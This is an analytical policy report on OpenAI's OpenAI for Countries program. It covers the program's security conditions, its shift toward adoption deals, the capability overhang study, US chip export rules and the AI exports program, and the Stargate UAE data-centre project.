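Lehane presented the launch as urgent, telling Axios there was "a window" in which OpenAI could help much of the world build on democratic AI, at a moment when countries would have to choose between it and autocratic AI. He was using the op-ed's argument to sell the program. Axios added that expanding abroad would also help OpenAI's enormous investments pay off. Lehane also allowed for much smaller deals, saying that some places might want only "an inference model for a specific purpose".

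Three weeks after the launch, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, spoke at a conference in Malaysia. Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, raised the problem that most countries can't afford a data centre that costs billions of dollars. Kwon repeated Altman's line that infrastructure is destiny but said the program was "not just about having capital". He said OpenAI would work with poorer countries according to their needs, and described the division of labour by saying, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering."

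The metaphor fairly describes an offer in which OpenAI makes the model and a government decides which schools or clinics use it. But a car buyer owns the engine, whereas OpenAI keeps the model and can change or withdraw it. Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati AI company G42, spoke on the same panel and was more cautious about how much independence countries could expect. He argued that where costs are too high, countries will have to be inventive, for instance by using open-source models for particular government services. G42 was OpenAI's main partner in the UAE, so he had no obvious reason to criticize the program.

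The Decoder was more critical, saying that the program envisages cooperation under American leadership rather than European independence. It also criticized OpenAI's separate economic plan for Europe, which called on the European Union to expand its computing capacity by 300% by 2030 and set up a €1 billion fund for pilot projects, but contained few firm commitments from OpenAI itself. Under the heading "Europe Expected to Invest—But Not Decide", The Decoder concluded that Europe's role was largely undefined, apart from supplying a market and infrastructure for American AI. The program's launch terms are similarly unbalanced, because OpenAI asks partners to invest in the wider project but offers them no vote on how it develops.

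### The conditions in the security paper

OpenAI put its priorities more bluntly on 17 May 2025, in a short paper on the program's security. There OpenAI listed three principles that guide its pursuit of its mission abroad:

- keep and extend "our technology leadership"
- build a broad international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI"
- keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America

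Partner countries appear only in the second of these, as members of the coalition. The third limits what they can expect, because a partner's data centre may be large and modern but the best ones are to stay in the United States. OpenAI doesn't say whether "our" leadership means its own or the country's. Elsewhere in the paper it treats the two as much the same, writing that "OpenAI and the United States" have a unique opportunity to shape the technology.

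The phrase "U.S.-built" also changes the program's goal. At the launch, OpenAI had defined democratic AI by how people develop and use it, so a French or Korean model could qualify. A European model that met all of OpenAI's democratic principles would not advance the new goal of promoting only American democratic AI, and would count as competition, although free competition is one of those principles.

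The rest of the paper is about protecting the models. OpenAI promises several layers of defence, including security built into the hardware and a "zero-trust" design, which checks every request, even those from inside the network. It says it will guard against physical intrusion, disloyal staff, supply-chain tampering and advanced hacking, and will strengthen its defences as the models become more capable.

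Two of the measures directly affect partners. OpenAI says it will oversee everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and that nobody will gain such access "without our direct approval". This presumably refers to people who work with the systems, not ordinary ChatGPT users. A foreign company or ministry could therefore own the building and the chips and still need OpenAI's permission before its own engineers could access the model.

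OpenAI will also use its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking and limiting severe dangers from its models, to evaluate the risks before each deployment of a new model. It warns that some advanced models may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments", so a country could host a data centre and not receive the newest model. The paper gives no criteria or deadline for these decisions and doesn't provide for appeals or outside review.

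There are good reasons for strict controls. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without OpenAI's safeguards, and each new site gives thieves another place to try. American critics of the Gulf data centres also raised national security concerns. But the controls leave the important technical decisions with OpenAI, which is awkward for a program it promotes partly on the grounds of sovereignty.

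OpenAI has since added two links to its launch announcement. One, dated 12 September 2025, leads to a paper on the program's guiding principles, and the other leads to the localisation rules of February 2026. The original offer, including the request that partners invest in Stargate, still appears unchanged above the links.

### Osborne and the turn to adoption

In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, to run the program from London. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) described his job as working with governments to build AI infrastructure. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described it more broadly, saying governments need help understanding how AI fits into their economic strategy and public services. A former finance minister is useful in this role because he knows how governments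 make spending decisions and knows many of the people who make them.

Five weeks later Osborne announced a change of emphasis at an OpenAI event alongside the World Economic Forum in Davos. The new offerings were mostly about getting people to use AI:

- Education: access to ChatGPT and other tools for schools and universities, training for teachers and students, and research on how AI affects learning.
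- Health: work with ministries and hospitals, building on new versions of ChatGPT for patients and clinicians.
- Skills: courses and certificates that employers recognise, starting in a limited number of countries.
- Cybersecurity: help for governments in protecting people and public services from scams, fraud and cybercrime.
- Disaster response: systems to prepare for and respond to natural disasters, with a flood warning project under discussion with South Korea's water authority.

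Start-up accelerators completed the list. Some of these were still only ideas, and OpenAI said it was "exploring" partnerships on disasters.

Osborne (2026) also gives a new reason for the program in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, writing that OpenAI launched it to help governments "put AI and its gains into the hands of more people". The launch announcement had opened with countries that wanted help building infrastructure like Stargate. Osborne doesn't mention democratic AI or China, and warns that a few countries will pull ahead of the rest economically in ways that are hard to reverse. Governments that don't want to take sides between Washington and Beijing can accept this reason more easily, though OpenAI kept the democratic language for several of the country entries in the report it released the same day.

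Education was the most developed of the new offerings. Its first partners were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and the association of Italy's university rectors. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added Singapore and published early figures. In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators had completed training, and 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. In Slovakia, more than 90% of the university educators surveyed said they were more productive. These figures show that teachers are using the tools, but not whether students learn more. OpenAI is studying that question with the University of Tartu and Stanford, using data from more than 20,000 Estonian students, and has promised to publish the findings.

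OpenAI continued to pursue infrastructure. RTÉ reported from Davos that it was still urging governments to build more data centres. In April 2026 OpenAI paused its British project, Stargate UK, and said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed. By September Osborne was looking for data-centre partners in Canada, which he said had the energy and the land (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*).

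The change probably has several causes. Only some countries have the cheap power and the money that a large data centre needs, while almost any government can sign an agreement on teacher training. Adoption deals are also quicker and cheaper for OpenAI, and they can bring in customers. OpenAI has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to expanding computing capacity, and it needs many more people and institutions to use and pay for that capacity.

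### The capability overhang study

Osborne based his case on OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). The overhang is OpenAI's name for the gap between what AI tools can do and what most people use them for. The idea is that models have improved faster than people's habits, so many users ask simple questions of a system that could carry out long, complicated tasks.

To measure this, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text a reasoning model produces as it works through a problem before answering. Harder questions usually need more of them, so OpenAI took the number per monthly user as a sign of how deeply people use ChatGPT, and called this "thinking capabilities". It counted only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay about $20 a month and all have the same access to reasoning models.

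OpenAI then compared the median user with the "power user" at the 95th percentile. The power user used seven times as many reasoning tokens in total and almost three times as many per message, which suggests that power users both ask harder questions and send a little over twice as many messages. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as many tokens as the median subscriber.

The comparison covered more than 70 countries with large numbers of ChatGPT users. Subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. In a separate comparison of all account holders, people in Singapore sent more than three times as many messages about coding as people in a typical country. Countries differed much less in simpler uses, such as looking up information.

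OpenAI acknowledges the main weakness of counting only subscribers. In a poor country $20 a month is a large share of income, so the people who pay it are probably unusually keen users. This may be why Pakistan and Morocco rank so high. We can learn little from the result about the average Pakistani, or about the many people who use ChatGPT for free, and countries could rank quite differently if their whole populations were counted. OpenAI argues that its figures are conservative in one respect, because they exclude customers on the more expensive Pro plan and developers who use the models through their own software.

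Reasoning tokens are also an uncertain guide to value, since they measure how much work the model did rather than how much the user gained. A doctor who gets a correct two-line answer may benefit more than a student who runs a long calculation out of curiosity. OpenAI calls the measure only one proxy and also looked at tasks and tools. It links deeper use with economic gains by citing a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But workers whose jobs suit AI would probably both use the advanced features and save time, so the features may not have caused the time savings.

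A larger problem is that the sevenfold gap could exist even if everyone used ChatGPT as much as they needed, since most products have a minority of very heavy users. OpenAI concedes that comparing users with each other doesn't measure the limits of what the tools can do. The study does offer some support for the turn to adoption, because it found large differences among people who already had the same product, and more data centres alone would not remove those. Similarly, 19% of active users of ChatGPT's business version had never tried its data analysis tool. But the study can't show that a national program would change people's habits, or that a country would be richer if it did. OpenAI sells the product it wants governments to use more, so independent evidence on both points would be very valuable.

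### The size of the program

In January 2026 OpenAI counted partnerships in 11 countries: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. It put their combined population at more than 350 million and their combined GDP at about $15.4 trillion. These are national totals and don't measure how many people the program has reached. Some of the partners are companies rather than governments. In Germany, for example, OpenAI works with the software company SAP to supply its models to public agencies.

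OpenAI nominally passed its goal of ten projects in under nine months. The goal was for infrastructure collaborations, however, and by OpenAI's own descriptions only six of the 11 partnerships involved new data centres or computing capacity: those in Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. OpenAI has since paused the British project.

Other, larger figures in circulation do not refer to signed partnerships. When Osborne joined, Lehane said that the program had already worked with more than 50 countries on matters such as training and safety standards, and that 30 governments had expressed interest in joining, according to Newswav's *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI*.

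Malta, Singapore and Chile joined during 2026, bringing the total to at least 14 countries by November. Four more countries, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia and Trinidad and Tobago, take part in the education program but do not appear on the January list. None of the three new partnerships includes a data centre, and the latest, with Chile, is modest. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes a non-binding memorandum with the science ministry on training officials and mentoring start-ups, with no commitment to invest or buy anything. The two sides will settle later what each provides. Even so, OpenAI announced it as a partnership with the support of the US Commerce Department, through a scheme that promotes American AI abroad.

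## What OpenAI asks of Washington and what Washington controls

OpenAI can promise a foreign government a data centre but not the chips for it, because exporting the best chips to many destinations requires a US licence. Partnerships without a data centre also depend on Washington, because export law can cover access to a model. OpenAI has sent the US government a long list of requests.

### How a foreign site gets its chips

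A site abroad goes through several stages before it can run OpenAI's models, and someone can refuse at each one:

1. The host government and a developer agree on a site. The host can withhold land, permits or a grid connection, and OpenAI can decline to be the customer.
2. For some sensitive destinations, the US Commerce Department and the host government negotiate a ceiling on the number of chips. Either side can walk away.
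3. The exporter applies for a licence, if the destination requires one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can refuse or attach conditions. The departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy can object.
4. The supplier delivers the chips. When supply is short, Nvidia and the firms that build servers around its chips can put other customers first.
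5. The operator runs the site under the agreed conditions. BIS monitors compliance and can refuse later shipments.
6. OpenAI decides which of its models to install. It can hold one back for security reasons, and so, in practice, can the US government.

The host country has most of its power at the beginning. After that, American officials and companies make most of the decisions.

In November 2026, Qatar negotiated U.S. authorisation for the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets rules on physical and remote access and requires "know your customer" checks to establish who is really using the chips. The department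 also linked the deal to a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes Qatari investment in the United States, so a buyer's money seems to matter as well as its security.

The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", the name US agencies have used for AI since autumn 2026. The White House issued an executive order on super intelligence that September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

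### The three tiers OpenAI proposed

In March 2025, OpenAI set out what it wanted from export policy in a submission to the White House science office for the coming AI Action Plan. The government then still had the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued that January. It sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that most of them could import. Lehane (2025), who signed the submission, asked the new administration to keep the tiers, remove the national caps and move more countries into the top tier.

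He approached the question partly as a salesman would. The "total addressable market" for American AI was the whole world except China and its few allies. The "serviceable addressable market" was the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails", and Washington should help as many of them as possible to commit. He proposed the following terms:

| Tier | Countries | Access to US chips | Possible conditions |
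|---|---|---|---|
| I | US allies, and others that commit to democratic AI principles and pose a low risk of passing chips on | No national cap | No work for the armed forces or intelligence services of Tier III countries; no Chinese-made equipment; control by companies based in Tier I; strong cybersecurity and staff checks |
| II | Countries that have failed to stop controlled chips or technology from reaching Tier III | Allowed for buyers that meet stricter terms | Tier I security rules, extra controls on company governance, and protections built into the hardware |
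| III | China, countries aligned with it, and others under a US arms embargo | Strict controls on advanced chips | Controls could expand to chips for large-scale inference and to parts for making chips |

Under this plan, the US government would write the democratic principles and other countries would commit to them. A country's record of keeping chips from reaching China would matter at least as much as its form of government. An autocracy with a good record could enter Tier I by making the commitment, while a democracy that had let chips reach China would start in Tier II. Lehane did not say where he would put a country with a good record that declined to commit.

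The submission also contains an earlier definition of democratic AI, which ruled out governments using AI to control their citizens "or to threaten or coerce other states". OpenAI left the second part out of its examples when it launched OpenAI for Countries two months later. The earlier wording is more demanding, and it could be awkward for Washington as well as Beijing if a government used access to AI as a threat. Lehane himself suggested that the United States use Tier II countries' interest in American AI as leverage to encourage them to invest in America, much as OpenAI soon asked its own partners to do.

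### Chinese technology, state laws and copyright

Lehane wanted Washington to coordinate "global bans" on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He also proposed a ban in Tier I data centres on Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. He compared DeepSeek to Huawei and warned that the party could force DeepSeek to alter its models to cause harm. He said Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand.

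A company can remove the risk to its data by running the open weights on its own servers, but someone could still have trained hidden behaviour into the model. A general ban would remove both risks, and it would also remove a cheap competitor to OpenAI.

At home, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws. Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year and argued that they would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, because states would find it harder to enforce the laws against Chinese companies. He proposed that developers voluntarily share information about risks and capabilities with the federal government. In return, they would get help against spies and hackers, easier routes to government contracts and protection from liability. Congress would have to pass a law to grant that protection, which would include an exemption from state rules on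 the security of the most advanced models.

OpenAI wanted the government to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted works under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's consent. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

He also asked Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms. He cited as unhelpful the copyright policies of the European Union, which lets rights holders opt out of having their work used for training, and the United Kingdom, which was considering a similar rule. The United Kingdom and several EU countries are now partners in OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI was asking the US government to resist laws that future partners had adopted or were considering, which is hard to reconcile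 with a promise to help them govern AI in their own way.

### Requests for power and public finance

The submission also covered construction. OpenAI supported government purchase guarantees, tax credits and loans for data centres, and proposed a law to speed up new power lines, which can take ten years or more to build. It also suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets officials prioritise certain orders, to get gas turbines and transformers to data centres sooner. A proposed "Compact for AI" would give the United States and its allies easier access to capital and supply chains in return for common security standards. It resembles OpenAI for Countries, except that governments would run it.

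OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025) develops the plans for energy. Its main new idea is an "American AI Leadership Reserve", which OpenAI compares to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. The comparison is loose, because nobody can store computing capacity. The proposal is closer to a long-term contract in which the government would secure access to compute for years ahead. Investors, including foreign ones, would then be more confident that new American data centres and power plants would have a customer.

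OpenAI also repeated its call for "AI Economic Zones", where developers would get faster permits and, in some cases, national security waivers from environmental review. It suggested that towns around Stargate sites get training centres, grants of computing time and "AI trusts", which would pay residents a share of a project's profits, much as Alaska shares its oil revenue. OpenAI for Countries has no equivalent offer for communities that host sites abroad.

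In an introduction addressed to Europe, Lehane urged the European Commission to be ambitious with its planned "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres). But elsewhere in the paper, OpenAI says the point of building is to ensure that AI around the world "is based on American rather than PRC technology". European data centres would serve that aim if they ran American models, but not if they helped a European rival replace those models.

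### Whether the contest with China is a sales argument

Nearly all of these requests would help OpenAI commercially. GZERO Media (2025) summarised the March submission as three requests: free use of copyrighted material, protection from state regulation, and more export controls against Chinese competitors. OpenAI cited rivalry with China in support of policies with little else in common, from fair use to gas turbines, and a sceptic can reasonably object that this rivalry has become an all-purpose justification. Each policy would lower OpenAI's costs, open a market or weaken a competitor, so the company has reason to exaggerate the threat from China. It also knows more about the technology than most of the officials it is trying to persuade.

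OpenAI's later conduct on chip exports strengthens this objection. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, summarises what congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico. In March 2025 OpenAI supported "strict export controls" on China, but its June 2026 proposal for a federal framework had one line about strengthening export controls, with no mention of China. By October, members of Congress who wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill were not getting the support they had counted on from OpenAI.

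In the meantime, Nvidia, which opposes the restrictions, completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026 and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of the Ohio campus. President Trump had also become close to Nvidia, and one lobbyist told Politico, "There is no appetite to challenge the president at this moment." If a Chinese lead is as dangerous as OpenAI has said, this was a poor time for OpenAI to stop arguing for the restrictions, which are one of the main ways to prevent it.

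Despite this episode, OpenAI may have believed its argument. Altman has since given a substantive reason to doubt chip limits, that models can cross borders more easily than chips. OpenAI also gave up something by falling silent, because stricter controls would have weakened Chinese rivals and left more chips for American buyers. Anthropic still supports several of the chip bills and left a trade group in September over the group's efforts to soften them, but Anthropic also gains when Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

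The more general reply is that a policy can benefit the company asking for it and still be justified. A vaccine maker profits when a government buys vaccines, and the vaccines may still be worth buying. People who sincerely believed that democracies needed more computing power might well start a company to build it. So we have to judge each request on its merits.

Some of the requests meet that test better than others. Security rules for foreign data centres have a clear purpose regardless of who profits from them, since stolen model weights and diverted chips would help any hostile state. Building power lines faster would benefit many industries. The case on copyright is weaker, because American law has little effect on what Chinese developers train on, and the same reasoning would excuse American firms from almost any costly law that their rivals ignore. OpenAI would need to show that licensing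 or opt-outs would slow its models enough to change who leads, but its submission only asserts this. The request on state laws is weakest where it covers the security of advanced models, because OpenAI offered only voluntary cooperation in exchange.

### From the diffusion rule to export packages

The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, less than a week after OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries. The withdrawal removed the caps OpenAI disliked, but also the tiers it had wanted to keep. Washington has since negotiated separately with several Gulf states, including the UAE, whose Stargate site needed American licences for its chips.

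The administration then turned to promoting exports. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for selling complete packages of American AI abroad. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes the program's launch that October and its aim of reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), which announced the call for proposals, a senior trade official said American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". Altman had made much the same case in his op-ed. The department has since renamed the program the American SI Exports Program.

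The rules appear in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Companies form a consortium that can supply all five layers of an AI system:

- chips, servers, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines and labelling
- AI models
- security
- applications for particular uses, such as schools or hospitals

Each consortium has an "anchor member", an American company with international experience that submits the proposal and deals with the government. The department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States, though it can approve one that falls short. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of any company that owns a model in the package. The department can make exceptions for foreign companies, but only in packages for their home countries. Consortia may not include Chinese companies or models that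 Chinese companies developed, even open-weight ones. The Commerce Secretary decides whether each package is in the national interest, after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office.

These tests apply to the sellers. OpenAI had proposed that buyers commit to democratic principles, but the notice contains no such condition. The program promotes AI because it is American, whether or not anyone uses it democratically, and an unelected government can buy a package if the exporter gets any required licence.

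### What the chosen consortia gain

The department received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). It chose the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office that will be the main national gateway for these exports.

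A place on the menu brings introductions to foreign officials, faster review of licence applications and priority referrals to federal agencies that offer finance. Applicants could ask for help including loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. But the notice rules out any guarantee of a licence, loan or sale. BIS can still refuse an application after a faster review, and each lending agency applies its own standards.

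Finance may matter more than speed. An American loan could let countries build large data centres they couldn't otherwise afford, but they would then depend on Washington for credit as well as chips.

Constantin reports that OpenAI is one of the program's "anchor partners". If that means the same as "anchor member", OpenAI leads a consortium and answers to the department for its proposal. The program is also behind OpenAI's memorandum with Chile. Since 30 November, companies have been able to seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers. That suits OpenAI better because many of its agreements cover only ChatGPT and training.

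The administration also planned to name more than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, as "national champions", according to a Wall Street Journal report (described in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*). The label is meant to help them win foreign customers from Chinese rivals. China is also promoting its own companies, and in October Chinese state media said the government had cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas.

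Some critics doubt that the AI exports program will change much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the administration should use it for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If a country would buy American AI without public help, that help subsidizes the seller and gains the United States nothing.

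The program's rules partly address this criticism. Applicants have to name the foreign competition in their target markets, and the department says the case is generally stronger where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a hostile country's. But applicants don't have to name a buyer, the department doesn't rank proposals, and it set no limit on how many it would approve. Salesforce, one of the 33, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it would probably have kept selling abroad without the program. The first group is only a few weeks old, so nobody can yet compare its sales with what the companies would have sold on their own.

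### The rule on remote access

Export controls traditionally apply to goods that cross a border, so a Chinese company that can't import an Nvidia chip could rent one in a data centre in another country and use it over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on 15 November 2026 to close this gap. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which also directed the bureau to issue it. Several parts of the government besides the Commerce Department can therefore shape what a foreign site may do.

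According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers and anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers. The aim is to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models. The government also imposed a new licence requirement on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the licences.

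The rule limits what OpenAI's partners can do with spare capacity. The operator of a large site will now have to check who is behind each customer and turn some away, so the host country can't simply rent part of the site to the highest bidder. Singapore's case also shows that a partnership with OpenAI gives a country no special standing in Washington. Singapore joined OpenAI for Countries in 2026 and was on the list of riskier destinations the same year. In effect, the US government has brought back something like OpenAI's second tier.

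BIS issued this as an "interim final" rule, which let it act without first asking for public comment, so partner governments had no formal chance to object in advance. Eight days later the Commerce Department announced its deal with Qatar, so the government is tightening access for some countries while opening it for others. A company planning a site that will take years to build has to guess what access each country will have by then.

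### Government review of new models

A site that has all its chips still needs a model to run on them. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, and by autumn the administration was reviewing advanced models before their release. The administration describes these reviews as cooperation, and Robles reports that Vice President Vance said it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system for models.

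The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so few people know whether it limits what companies may share with allies. Conner lists this question as open, along with which models the framework covers and who may read it. A related "trusted partner" program gives selected companies access to the most advanced models before the public, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found widespread uncertainty about how it works.

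Allied governments want early access partly so they can test models for dangers before their citizens use them. Existing law may already hinder this, since OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 to loosen some export rules for safety testing. Washington can also cut off foreign users without the new framework. It restricted Anthropic's models in June under its export powers, and it could do the same to a model running in a partner's data centre. A government that signs with OpenAI today therefore can't know in advance whether or when it will receive the newest models.

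## Stargate UAE

The UAE was the first country to join OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI announced the agreement on 22 May 2025, about two weeks after it launched the program. The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies on the Persian Gulf and bans political parties, which makes this the hardest agreement to reconcile with the phrase "democratic AI". It is also the fullest example of what the program can involve, because it combines a very large data centre, Emirati investment in the United States, a promise about public access to ChatGPT and, since November 2026, work inside the government of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate.

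### The partners and the plan

A week before OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest outside the United States, covering 10 square miles and running on nuclear, solar and gas power. Stargate UAE is the campus's first gigawatt, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the gigawatt at $30 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the somewhat smaller Stargate site at Milam, Texas.

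OpenAI named its partners without explaining what each would do, but the companies gave more detail in a joint statement the same day:

| Party | What it is | Role in Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Abu Dhabi AI company | Builds the campus and leads the project |
| Khazna Data Centres | G42's data-centre company | Develops the site |
| OpenAI | | Operates the cluster with Oracle and is its first customer |
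| Oracle | American cloud company | Operates the cluster with OpenAI |
| Nvidia | American chip designer | Supplies the AI chips |
| Cisco | American maker of network equipment | Supplies networking and security |
| SoftBank | Japanese investment group | Partner with no specific task announced |

OpenAI had already formed a partnership with G42 in October 2023, nine months before Altman's op-ed about keeping AI out of authoritarian hands.

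Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, OpenAI's local builder. He also chairs MGX, one of OpenAI's main investors and a shareholder in Stargate. As chair of Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology, he has a leading role in the AI policy of the emirate that hosts the site.

The campus is meant mainly for American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce says its computing capacity is "reserved for US hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, "and approved cloud service providers". The U.S. and UAE governments promised to jointly check who uses it and to stop the technology from reaching third countries. Reserving its largest site for foreign firms limits the UAE's own use of it, which fits awkwardly with OpenAI's description of the program as a way to build "sovereign AI capability".

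OpenAI also says the site could provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius, "reaching up to half the world's population". That figure is the share of people who live close enough to Abu Dhabi to get quick answers from a server there, but one gigawatt could not support heavy use by all of them. The emphasis on distance suggests that the partners see the site mostly as a place for inference, because distance from users hardly matters in training.

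### Emirati investment in American sites

OpenAI did not say how much the UAE had promised to invest in Stargate's American sites. But the White House said that month that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. At $30 billion a gigawatt, matching Stargate UAE alone would cost about $30 billion, and matching the whole campus about $150 billion.

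It is unclear how much of this money is new. MGX became one of Stargate's first shareholders in January 2025, four months before the agreement. OpenAI also cited an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, which covers far more than AI. To show that the exchange was as balanced as it sounds, the partners would need to publish which American sites the UAE has paid for since May 2025 and the capacity of those sites.

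### What OpenAI promised about ChatGPT

OpenAI wrote that the UAE would "become the first country in the world to enable ChatGPT nationwide", and explained that this meant giving people across the country "the ability to access OpenAI's technology". It did not mention the ChatGPT Plus plan, a price or a date. Soon after the announcement, many news sites reported that everyone in the UAE would get Plus for free, which OpenAI had not promised.

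Taken literally, the promise adds little, because people in the UAE could already use ChatGPT. OpenAI and the government may have meant that they would bring it into schools, ministries and hospitals, which OpenAI listed among the sectors it would support. The later agreement with Malta was firmer, specifying which plan people would receive, for how long and on what condition.

Access does not seem to be the UAE's main problem. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) links to a ranking that puts the country first in the world for AI adoption, at 70.1% of working-age people. Because use is already so widespread, the government probably has more to gain from changing how its own offices and large companies work, which is the focus of the November 2026 agreements.

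### G42's ties to China and the wait for chips

G42 had worked closely with Chinese companies before it became OpenAI's partner. It ran a COVID-19 testing laboratory with the Chinese genetics company BGI, used equipment from Huawei and held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company denied wrongdoing and said the next month that it had sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The agreement, which the US and UAE governments supported, required G42 to remove Chinese equipment.

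This history made the export licences contentious. The Commerce Department did not authorise G42 to buy its chips until November 2025, six months after the two presidents unveiled the campus. Press reports that autumn gave two reasons for the delay. Some American officials still feared that China would get the chips or use them remotely, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted the UAE to settle its investments in the United States first. The second reason is unrelated to security and suggests that Washington was using the licences as leverage to attract capital.

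The licence allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025). Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, said the country then had only a "couple of thousand" chips. He compared the change to accelerating from 5 to about 250 kilometres an hour.

Even so, 35,000 chips would not fill the first phase. A GB300 needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so all 35,000 would draw about 70 megawatts, or around a third of the 200 megawatts due in 2026. Filling the full gigawatt would take about half a million GB300s. American companies at the site, such as Oracle, can apply for their own licences, so G42's allowance does not necessarily limit the project. But G42 and its partners will have to apply for more licences many times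 before the campus is full, and each application gives American officials another chance to refuse or to ask for something in return.

### Construction during a war

Construction moved quickly at first. By December 2025 more than 5,000 workers were on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. Al Mubarak said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, and Kamel reports that G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in about three years.

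The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran answered their airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces, including the UAE. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters confirmed in an investigation carried by The Straits Times that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

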